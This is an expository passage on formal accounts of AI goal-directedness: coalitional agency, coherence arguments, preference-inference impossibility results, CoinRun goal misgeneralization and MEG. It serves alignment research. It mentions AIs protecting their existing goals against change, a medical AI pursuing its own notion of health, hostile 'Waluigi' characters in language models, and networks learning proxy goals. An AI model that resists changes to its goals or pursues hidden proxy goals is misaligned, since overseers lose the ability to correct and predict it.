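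Carlsmith admitted to not being fully clear about the distinction, treated it as a matter of degree and placed humans somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do a task that nobody has set before and often do it decently on the first attempt, which looks like the work of a general engine. But the same person may want a biscuit only when walking past the jar, and may act on "honesty is the best policy" without calculating whether honesty pays. Carlsmith expected this mixture to persist in advanced AI. Varied surroundings favour explicit reasoning, while a narrow range of tasks favours fast rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in another market.

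One of Carlsmith's examples shows why messy minds are a problem for a formal account. Two equally able men apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, whereas Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. If goals and abilities were separate, Bob should do the job as well as Fred, since he has every reason to try. But Bob would probably be slower, because his compassion also affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. An account that describes an agent by one function for what it wants and another for what it can do cannot easily represent this effect.

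Messy systems can still be predicted by their goals. Most people are messy in Carlsmith's sense, and their friends predict them well. Messy systems can also be dangerous, as human history shows. Messiness is mainly a problem for definitions that require a separate goal somewhere inside the system, and for predictions about situations very different from any the system has met, where its local habits may stop working toward the same end. Carlsmith assumed for the purposes of his report that the AIs in question would pursue goals coherently in new situations, but he listed confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how thinking about alignment might be substantially misguided.

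### Ngo's change of mind

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended studying the mathematics of agents without experiments. Altair argued that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that researchers need to understand the information they already have more than they need new information. A reply objected that only experiments can separate each mathematical model that captures something real from the huge number of similar-looking models that don't. It added that researchers could already test a theory of agency on humans and current AI models. The commenter also doubted the comparison with the theory of computation, because computation may be unusual among intuitive ideas in having such a neat formal version.

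Another commenter, aysja, answered that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing's abstract computing machines all came largely from reasoning of this kind. Most experiments also lead nowhere, yet nobody concludes that they are useless. Aysja's examples show that the method can work, but not how often, and the sceptic pointed out that scientists later checked the successful theories against experiments.

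The sceptic's comment quoted an old exchange in which Ngo had taken the same side. A reader had imagined two groups trying to work out how the planets move. One group insists on simple curves, the other says nature is too complicated for any rule, and the first group's successors find the answer. Ngo agreed about planets but asked the reader to imagine sociologists studying what makes people happy instead. Ngo thought the group that prefers simplicity might then spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified assumptions.

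In the same discussion in August 2025, Ngo reported having changed position "dramatically over the last few years". Ngo now endorsed something very close to the realism that the 2018 essay had criticised, and thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, although sociology had been Ngo's own example of a subject where that approach fails. When someone asked for a written account of the change, Ngo linked to another piece as the closest available.

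Ngo's change of mind doesn't refute the earlier argument, and Ngo did not explain in the comment where the comparison with fitness had gone wrong. But the "pretty hopeless" remark of 2020 no longer represents Ngo's view of formal theories of agency. Ngo still thinks that the ideal agent of standard theory is a poor guide to real ones, partly because such an agent, as theorists currently describe it, can't learn new concepts.

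### Agents made of agents

Ngo had already proposed a replacement, called coalitional agency, in March 2025. In this proposal, an agent is a group of cooperating subagents, each with its own goals and its own way of seeing the world. Ngo wanted a "scale-free" theory, in which the same principles would describe the parts of a mind, a whole person and an organisation. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo had considered whether AIs would reduce their goals to a single simple one as they became more intelligent, and suggested that they might resist this by protecting their existing goals.

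The division into subagents stops at parts with very simple tasks. Ngo described one that picks up a cup. It might assign 1 to holding the cup within the next second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over. This takes hardly any planning, so it makes little difference whether the subagent is called a planner or a habit. Larger agents benefit from having subagents that think in different ways. If one subagent proposes a clever, convoluted plan, another may find no flaw in its reasoning but still warn that similar plans usually fail.

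Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, saw the same need. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical treatment of systems where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. A corporation often qualifies, because both it and its employees have their own strategies. A random crowd probably doesn't, because the people in it are enough to explain what it does.

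Ngo used the sharing of a cake to show why the usual mathematics is inadequate. Suppose that subagent A gets a share x of the cake and subagent B gets the rest, 1 − x, and that each subagent's utility is simply the size of its share. The obvious way to combine them into one agent is to add their utilities with weights m and 1 − m:

m × x + (1 − m) × (1 − x) = (1 − m) + (2m − 1) × x

This is a straight line in x. If m is more than a half, the combined agent gives all the cake to A, and if m is less than a half, it gives it all to B. If m is a half, it doesn't care how they divide the cake. No choice of weights makes it prefer an equal division.

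The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group obeys the standard rules of expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A group that values fairness in itself therefore has to break one of these conditions. It could multiply the members' expected utilities, as in the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash. If subagent A gets a share x of the cake and B gets the rest, the product x × (1 − x) is 0.25 for an equal division and 0 when either gets everything. Such a group is indifferent between giving the whole cake to A and giving it to B, but it prefers tossing a coin to either, because the coin gives each of them an expected half. An agent that maximises expected utility and is indifferent between the first two options must also be indifferent between them and the coin toss.

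A critic thought that a coalition of this kind would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and obey it. Ngo replied that this is usually a bad deal for everybody. In the cake example, though, a coin toss for the whole cake is no worse than sharing, since it gives each subagent half on average. Ngo's reply works when extra cake matters less the more one has. If utility is the square root of the share, an equal division gives each subagent a utility of about 0.71, while a coin toss gives an expected utility of only 0.5. But in that case a sum with equal weights also favours an equal division. The example proves that a weighted sum can't express a concern for fairness as such, but not that minds need such a concern. Ngo agreed that coalitional agency needs much more mathematical structure before it is a meaningful theory.

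### The mathematics so far

The main formal work from this programme is *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, and defines the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. This definition follows how developers train language models, which is to maximise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. It also treats what an agent expects as what it favours. That would be odd for a person, who can expect rain without wanting it, but is less odd for a language model, whose probabilities determine which word it produces next.

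Logarithmic pooling combines the subagents by raising each one's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the products to sum to 1 across outcomes. A subagent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

Two subagents with equal weights might have three ways to spend an evening. Both favour dinner with friends, but the first would rather work than sleep, and the second would rather sleep.

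| | Work | Dinner | Sleep | First subagent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| Second subagent alone | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | −1.07 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.51 |
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.81 |

The first subagent does slightly better in the pool than alone, and by symmetry so does the second. The pool gives more weight to the dinner they both want and less to the options that one of them strongly disfavours. The plain average makes both worse off.

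Lee and colleagues proved that with a plain average, no group can make some members better off without making others worse off. With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't do it either. If one subagent gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8, the pooled probability lies between the two, which makes the first subagent better off and the second worse off. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off, but for some sets of subagents no choice of weights does so. A subagent that gains from joining a group may contain smaller subagents that lose.

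The paper applies this to the "Waluigi effect", in which users sometimes find it easier to bring out a hostile character in a language model after developers have trained it to be helpful. In Lee and colleagues' model, suppose that training gives more weight to a benevolent subagent, that no other subagent on its side loses weight, and that the system's overall behaviour hardly changes. Some opposing subagent must then gain weight to cancel the difference. The conclusion is sound, but it depends heavily on the behaviour staying almost the same, and developers who train a model to be more helpful usually want its behaviour to change.

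The theory does not yet resolve the problem in Ngo's cake example. Lee and colleagues combine utilities by a weighted sum, the rule that the example was meant to discredit, and then convert the result into probabilities. If each subagent's utility is linear in its share, the pool with equal weights is indifferent between all divisions, as before. The pool favours an equal division if each subagent instead gives every division a probability proportional to its own share. The utilities are then logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the shares, and the product is largest when the shares are equal. Fairness thus comes from an assumption about the subagents, and the paper does not explain how they might bargain over how to combine. It also describes only a single step in time, so it does not cover planning or learning new concepts.

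Another theorem shows that we can split any agent into any number of different subagents that reproduce the original when pooled. This resembles the problem that every policy fits some utility function. Requiring every subagent to benefit rules out some of these divisions, but it doesn't pick out a single correct one. Lee and colleagues say that their subagents need not correspond to anything a person could interpret or locate inside a trained network, and they don't claim to have identified such parts in any particular model.

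At a later stage of the plan, Ngo hopes to search a network's weights and internal activity for the patterns that a finished theory predicts, and then to map the AI's motives in increasing detail. Knowing which of the largest subagents were active might account for 80 per cent of the variation in the AI's choices, and knowing the next level down might account for 80 per cent of the rest. One commenter expected present-day networks to be "kludgy messes" without any such structure. Another replied that if powerful agents do tend towards such a structure, some sign of it should already be visible in current language models.

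## Why almost any behaviour fits some goal

The ideal agent of standard theory, which Ngo considers a poor guide to real agents, comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. People who worry about AI have often used it as a formal account of having a goal, but without restrictions on what counts as a goal, the account also covers behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

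### The expected-utility theorem

The theorem is about preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each possible outcome some probability. It has four axioms, which Demski lists in symbols and which come to this in words:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
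- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.

If an agent satisfies all four, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

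To see why, suppose the mouse in the maze likes cheese best, then a crumb, then nothing. We give cheese a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of cheese that the mouse likes exactly as much as a guaranteed crumb. If that chance is 0.3, we give the crumb a utility of 0.3. By independence, we can then replace a crumb in any gamble with a 0.3 chance of cheese, and the mouse will like the gamble just as much. An even chance of cheese or a crumb becomes a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 chance of cheese. Every gamble reduces in this way to a chance of cheese, which is its expected utility, and the mouse prefers the gamble with the highest. The utilities only summarise preferences the mouse already has, so it doesn't need to calculate anything.

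Real agents may not satisfy the axioms. People violate them in experiments, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, which means having a view about every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that these philosophers think rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually holds. Most decision theorists still require that an agent could fill in the missing judgements without violating the other axioms, transitivity in particular.

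The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. He starts with tea, pays to swap it for cocoa, pays to swap that for coffee, and pays again to get back to tea, which leaves him three pennies poorer. Researchers call arguments like this coherence arguments. A very intelligent AI could notice any such mistake that people could notice, so people should expect it to look to them like a maximiser of expected utility. This seems to suggest that the AI would relentlessly pursue some goal.

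### The twitching robot

Shah's 2018 post on coherence arguments rejected that last step. A robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator might twitch left, left and right before its battery dies. A utility function could assign 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven possible histories of three twitches. The robot would then have maximised this function, even though it doesn't want anything.

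The same trick works for a complete policy. At each step, the action that the policy would choose scores 1 and every other action scores 0. A researcher who had published this construction earlier pointed out that it can fail. Suppose the robot's next twitch will knock it off a table and end the run. Holding still once would lose a point now but could let the robot collect many more later, so twitching would not maximise the total. The fix is to score every later step 0 once the robot has departed from its policy.

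A utility function over whole histories can also make the man with the drinks look consistent, because it can assign value to going round in a circle. Nobody can prove from his purchases that he doesn't value this.

The theorem is still useful once someone has fixed what counts as an outcome. Shah later described it as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but a transitive agent's choices follow from a ranking of the ten. Adding gambles makes the number of pairs infinite, but ten numbers are still enough to describe the choices of an agent that satisfies the axioms. However, the theorem allows any ten numbers, and the case for worrying about AI depends on which outcomes get the high ones.

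### Restricting what counts as a goal

One response is to deny that such contrived functions are goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection, because what matters is whether maximising utility is the best explanation of the behaviour. A utility function that lists every twitch is about as long as the list of twitches, so it explains nothing, whereas "it wants cheese" is a short description that accounts for behaviour in thousands of mazes.

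A preference for simple goals rules out random twitching, but not a robot that always turns left, because "it wants to turn left" is as short as any goal. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the goal. "Cheese" is one word in English, but a description of cheese in pixels would be very long, so someone has to choose which language to use when measuring simplicity.

Another restriction allows only goals about the state of the world, not about the agent's own actions or the route it took, so turning left for its own sake doesn't count. By this standard, the man with the drinks has made a mistake, at least if he values money, because he ends up with the same drink and less money. But many ordinary human goals are partly about how things happen, such as winning a race without cheating or keeping a promise. The restriction also still allows a function that gives every state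 the same number, which every policy maximises.

Shah's main objection was that adopting the restriction means assuming that the agent cares about outcomes, which is a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove. There may be good reasons to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but they come from how people build AI, not from the theorem. For example, if reinforcement learning scores a system by where it ends up, it will tend to remove strategies that go round in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the coherence arguments at least create pressure towards consistently making favoured outcomes more likely. Shah could accept this, because it is a weaker claim than that every coherent agent has goals.

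Ngo concluded that coherence arguments apply to real agents only after someone restricts the preferences to features that people consider relevant. He preferred to speak openly of goal-directedness, because doing so acknowledges the human point of view involved. A formal measure can also include this restriction. For example, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance a goal about chosen features of the world predicts a policy.

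### One policy, three minds

Even if everyone agreed on which goals to allow, human mistakes would cause another problem, because an observer has to work out both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the actions. A reward function here gives a number to each action in each situation.

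Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer already knows the agent's complete policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they choose the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

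Suppose that the mouse always turns towards the cheese, whichever side it is on. At least three pairs fit:

| | Reward for turning towards the cheese | Reward for turning away | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational mouse | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational mouse | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Mouse with no preferences | 0 | 0 | Turn towards the cheese, whatever the rewards |

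More experiments won't help, because each pair reproduces the mouse's complete policy and so predicts the same move in every situation. This problem is worse than the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. A researcher can't tell from behaviour whether all the rewards have been multiplied by ten, but that ambiguity is harmless. Two different goals may recommend the same actions in one maze, but if the agent is rational, a researcher can tell them apart by trying other mazes. That method fails when the agent's rationality is also unknown.

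The choice of description matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse. On the first description a helper should bring cheese, on the second the helper should take it away, and on the third it makes no difference. A helper who doesn't know which description is true can reduce the possible loss by being cautious, but can't remove it. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 to the mouse and the wrong choice −1. A helper who picks wrongly loses 2 compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin gives 0 on average, so it loses 1, whichever of the first two descriptions is true. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, with no assumptions about rationality, any strategy for helping risks losing at least half as much as the worst strategy could.

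### Why the simplest description is not enough

Occam's razor, the practice of choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, gives little reason to reject the anti-rational mouse, though that theory looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the rational and anti-rational mice are almost equally simple, because a programmer can turn one program into the other by adding two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner's input.

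The mouse with no preferences is also hard to exclude, because a description without preferences need not be much more complex than the correct one, whatever that is. The same is true of people. If the shortest program that correctly describes a person, with their real goals and biases, is 1,000,000 bits long, an instruction to run its planner on its reward function might take another 100 bits, and the result is the person's policy. Another 100 bits might be enough to add a reward function that is 0 everywhere and a planner that ignores it and follows that policy. The resulting program describes a person with no preferences in 1,000,200 bits.

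The empty description may be much simpler than a reasonable one. A description of someone's goals and biases has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are, and a list of what the person does leaves this out. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct description would have to give the size of this effect for each person and each product. Judgements about what is rational also differ between and within cultures, and some people change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any description we would find reasonable is more complex than the empty one. They don't prove this, but their case doesn't depend on it, because the two minus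 signs already prevent Occam's razor from identifying what a person wants.

A critic could object that simplicity depends on the programming language, since in a specially designed language the correct description could be the single digit 0. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, basic operations such as adding a minus sign take very little code. This restriction is sensible, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help identify the correct description, because a program for the empty description runs about as fast as one for the policy itself.

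### What a normative assumption adds

Simplicity fails because the missing information is about how goals relate to actions. A normative assumption supplies that information. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, a mouse that turns left nine times in ten must value left more than right by ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. This rules out the anti-rational mouse, which would usually take the worse option, and the mouse with no preferences, which would turn left only half the time.

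A wrong assumption about someone's rationality can lead to wrong conclusions about their preferences. Under noisy rationality, a man who wants to give up smoking and fails every evening would appear to prefer smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong because human errors are often systematic. They hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will do better. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

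Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can also help identify its goal. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's mind as if it were a computer program could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

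This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and nothing in a brain is labelled. We could also watch Alice play when she knows what cards Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would settle the matter in practice, but they say it would do so only because we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people.

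People may still have goals, but anyone who proposes a formal account of those goals must choose and defend a normative assumption.

### The coin and the wall

In neural networks, researchers can create this kind of ambiguity on purpose and then test it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, which is 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Going right therefore earned as much reward as seeking the coin, just as turning left worked as well as seeking the cheese in the mazes where the cheese was always on the left.

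The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities, unlike a network that simply fails in unfamiliar surroundings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same result.

Counting the coins would not have revealed this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The trained network's score alone would fit an agent pursuing coins with moderate success, but the small difference from the baseline could come from being better at staying alive, and the network didn't seek out the coin when it passed one.

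Instead of just going right, the network might have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the network went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, another part of the system, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. So the network's actions fit the goal of going right, the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fits the goal the programmers rewarded.

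More varied training reduces the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the networks much more likely to go for it. In the replication, networks trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. New situations can remove this kind of ambiguity, unlike the kind in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Still, testing in new situations can't remove all of the ambiguity. Someone could argue that the network in the original experiment wanted the coin but could recognise it only beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues mention failure to recognise a moved coin as a possible explanation of such behaviour. The network's moves alone don't settle whether to call this a wrong goal or a wrong belief, because that depends on what one assumes the network can perceive.

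### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer could infer about new settings in general. They could give an exact answer because they made strong assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects in its world, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
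- The model is right about the effects of every available decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent grounded.
- The observer sees the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the utility that results, with enough variety to learn the effects of every decision.

This observer knows what the agent wants and that it is rational, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise. The only unknown is what the agent believes about situations outside its training.

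That is enough to make prediction difficult. In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients had high blood pressure. Half of these patients did well on A, and all of them did well on B. The AI's owners want to use it for people who also take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in the high range.

The training data show how the treatments work for the 40 per cent, but not how the other 60 per cent would respond if their blood pressure changed. A grounded AI could believe anything about how they would respond. It might expect A to work for as few as 20 or as many as 80 per cent of all patients, and B for as few as 40 or as many as 100 per cent. It could therefore think A is better by up to 40 percentage points, or B is better by up to 80. Both beliefs fit everything it did in training, so the observer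 can't rule out either choice.

With different training data, the observer could rule out A. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had high blood pressure and the treatments had worked just as well for them, the range would be 45 to 55 per cent for A and 90 to 100 per cent for B. Every possible belief would then favour B. The first theorem in the paper expresses this reasoning as a formula that an observer can calculate from behaviour. The formula gives the exact conditions under which the observer can rule out at least one decision after a change that sets some feature of the world to a known value. The observer is more likely to be able to do this if the new circumstances were common in training.

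Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. Some beliefs stay hidden even in familiar settings. For example, one proposed test of whether an AI means to be fair is whether it believes a person would have had the same result if they had belonged to a different group, and behaviour can't establish whether it believes this.

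Bellot and colleagues also considered an agent whose real goal differs from the one the observer measures. Suppose that the medical AI has its own idea of health, and that at least 90 per cent of patients who do well by the official measure also do well by the AI's. The AI might then consider A better by up to 64 points, or B better by up to 82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two goals are related, either treatment could be better by the full 100 points, and past behaviour gives no guidance. In CoinRun, going right and reaching the coin agreed perfectly throughout training, but nobody could tell from this which of the two the network would do when going right no longer led to the coin.

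These limits on what anyone can infer from behaviour are less severe when we know how the agent works. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about the structure of the agent's model can narrow the range of possible choices. Arghal and colleagues give these limits as one reason for examining a language model's internal activity as well as its actions.

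## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and the example of the medical AI both concern which goal an agent has. Researchers can also start from a proposed goal and measure how well it accounts for a system's behaviour. A high score doesn't prove that the system has this goal and no other, but it is evidence that the fit is more than luck.

### Agent or device

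*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns two of Dennett's stances into competing descriptions of the same system. A device description directly gives the system's response to each input. An agent description gives the system's goal, and the observer works out the responses from that.

Whether a device description or a goal description is better depends on the system. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict easily. A device description of AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its switching rule is about as simple as its goal.

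To compare the descriptions, the observer first gives each a probability of one half, then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

If an agent would produce some behaviour with probability 0.02 and a device would produce it with probability 0.005, and the system was equally likely beforehand to be either, the probability that it is an agent would be 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8.

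Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent has one balloon as its goal and takes a shortest route to it, apart from some proportion of mistakes. Each device chooses its next move based on the kind of cell ahead and its previous move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed ways of reacting. The observer averages over all the agents to get one probability and over all the devices to get the other.

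The results below are negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
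| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The method also classifies the slow trip to the blue balloon as an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device was unlikely to take even a clumsy route to it. Random moves fit both descriptions badly, but the method considers only these two, so it gives the device description a probability of 0.92.

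Some of these verdicts depend on which agents the observer considered. The triangle that turned at each wall could naturally be described as wanting to avoid walls, but the observer's list of possible goals included only the balloons. The triangle that switched balloons looks like an agent only if the observer allows agents to change goals. Otherwise, its agent score rises from 30.3 to 92.1, which is worse than its device score.

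A longer list of descriptions doesn't remove this dependence. Orseau and colleagues considered including every description that a computer could run, with more weight on shorter programs. But a device program can imitate any agent by including a planner, which adds only a fixed length to the program, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed what that extra length accounts for. They suggested also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This favours agent descriptions, because their planning isn't penalised, and everything may then look like an agent. To counter this, they proposed a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalise planning, and Orseau and colleagues call the question of whether a system is an agent "observer-relative".

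### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett but wanted a matter of degree. An evaluator computes their measure, MEG, as follows:

1. Choose the decisions to examine, the outcome they might be aimed at, and a utility for each outcome.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The resulting set of policies covers every level of competence.
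3. From this set, pick the policy that best predicts the system's actual choices. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the action taken.
4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, and add up the result over all the decisions.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. The mouse can see where it is, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With a single decision, the policies in step 2 all have the form

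P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. A β of 0 gives random movement, and an infinite β gives a mouse that never misses. If β is ln 2, the formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches this mouse exactly. Its score is then:

- prediction from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

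A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG score of 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MEG therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but doesn't distinguish a rational mouse from an anti-rational one. MacDermott and colleagues note that this can be changed by making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

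Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding a constant, does not change the score, because a different β compensates. The maximum score does increase with the number of choices, because a longer series can provide more evidence of a goal. It is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 6.9 for ten such choices. A score of 3 is therefore high for a mouse that makes five choices but low for one that makes fifty.

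Often the evaluator doesn't know which utility function to test. They might suspect that a video recommender is influencing its users' tastes, for example, without knowing in which direction. They then specify only the outcome, and MEG is the highest score that any utility function over that outcome achieves. For the mouse, there are effectively three to try: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

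MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem about intermediate goals. If the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only through the positions of the mouse and the cheese after its second step, the mouse must be at least as goal-directed towards those positions as towards eating. To prove this, they give each intermediate state a utility equal to the expected utility of what follows it. If eating is worth 1 and a position leads to eating nine times in ten, that position is worth 0.9. Every policy then has the same expected utility under either goal, so reaching good positions predicts the mouse's behaviour as well as eating does when each is treated as the mouse's goal.

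This theorem is useful for evaluating AI because evaluators don't have to wait a year for evidence that a system is aiming at something next year. The system must be equally goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. But tomorrow's state has to include everything through which the system's actions affect the later outcome. If an AI's plan depends on a bank account that nobody recorded, the theorem doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's data will show evidence of the goal.

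### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On three moves in ten, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for reaching the cliff, and −1 for every other square. The researchers measured MEG both for this reward and for an unknown utility function, which they searched for using a small neural network.

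The first experiment used policies that chose some share of their moves at random and otherwise took the best action. As this share rose from 10 to 50 per cent, MEG for the reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and MEG for an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Above 50 per cent, both approached 0, as they should.

However, 2.4 is very low for a policy that is right at least nine times in ten, since a perfect policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 in the second experiment. The score is probably this low because the policies in step 2 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the tested policies made random moves beside the cliff as often as anywhere else. A known-utility score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number.

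In the second experiment, the policies were perfect but the goal became easier, because the researchers enlarged it from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG for the actual reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| MEG for an unknown utility function | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

MEG for the actual reward mostly falls, though it rises slightly at the end. Many policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. The unknown-utility score stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. In the first column, this score is lower than the one for the actual reward, even though the best of all utility functions must do at least as well as any one of them. This is possible because the network's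 search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

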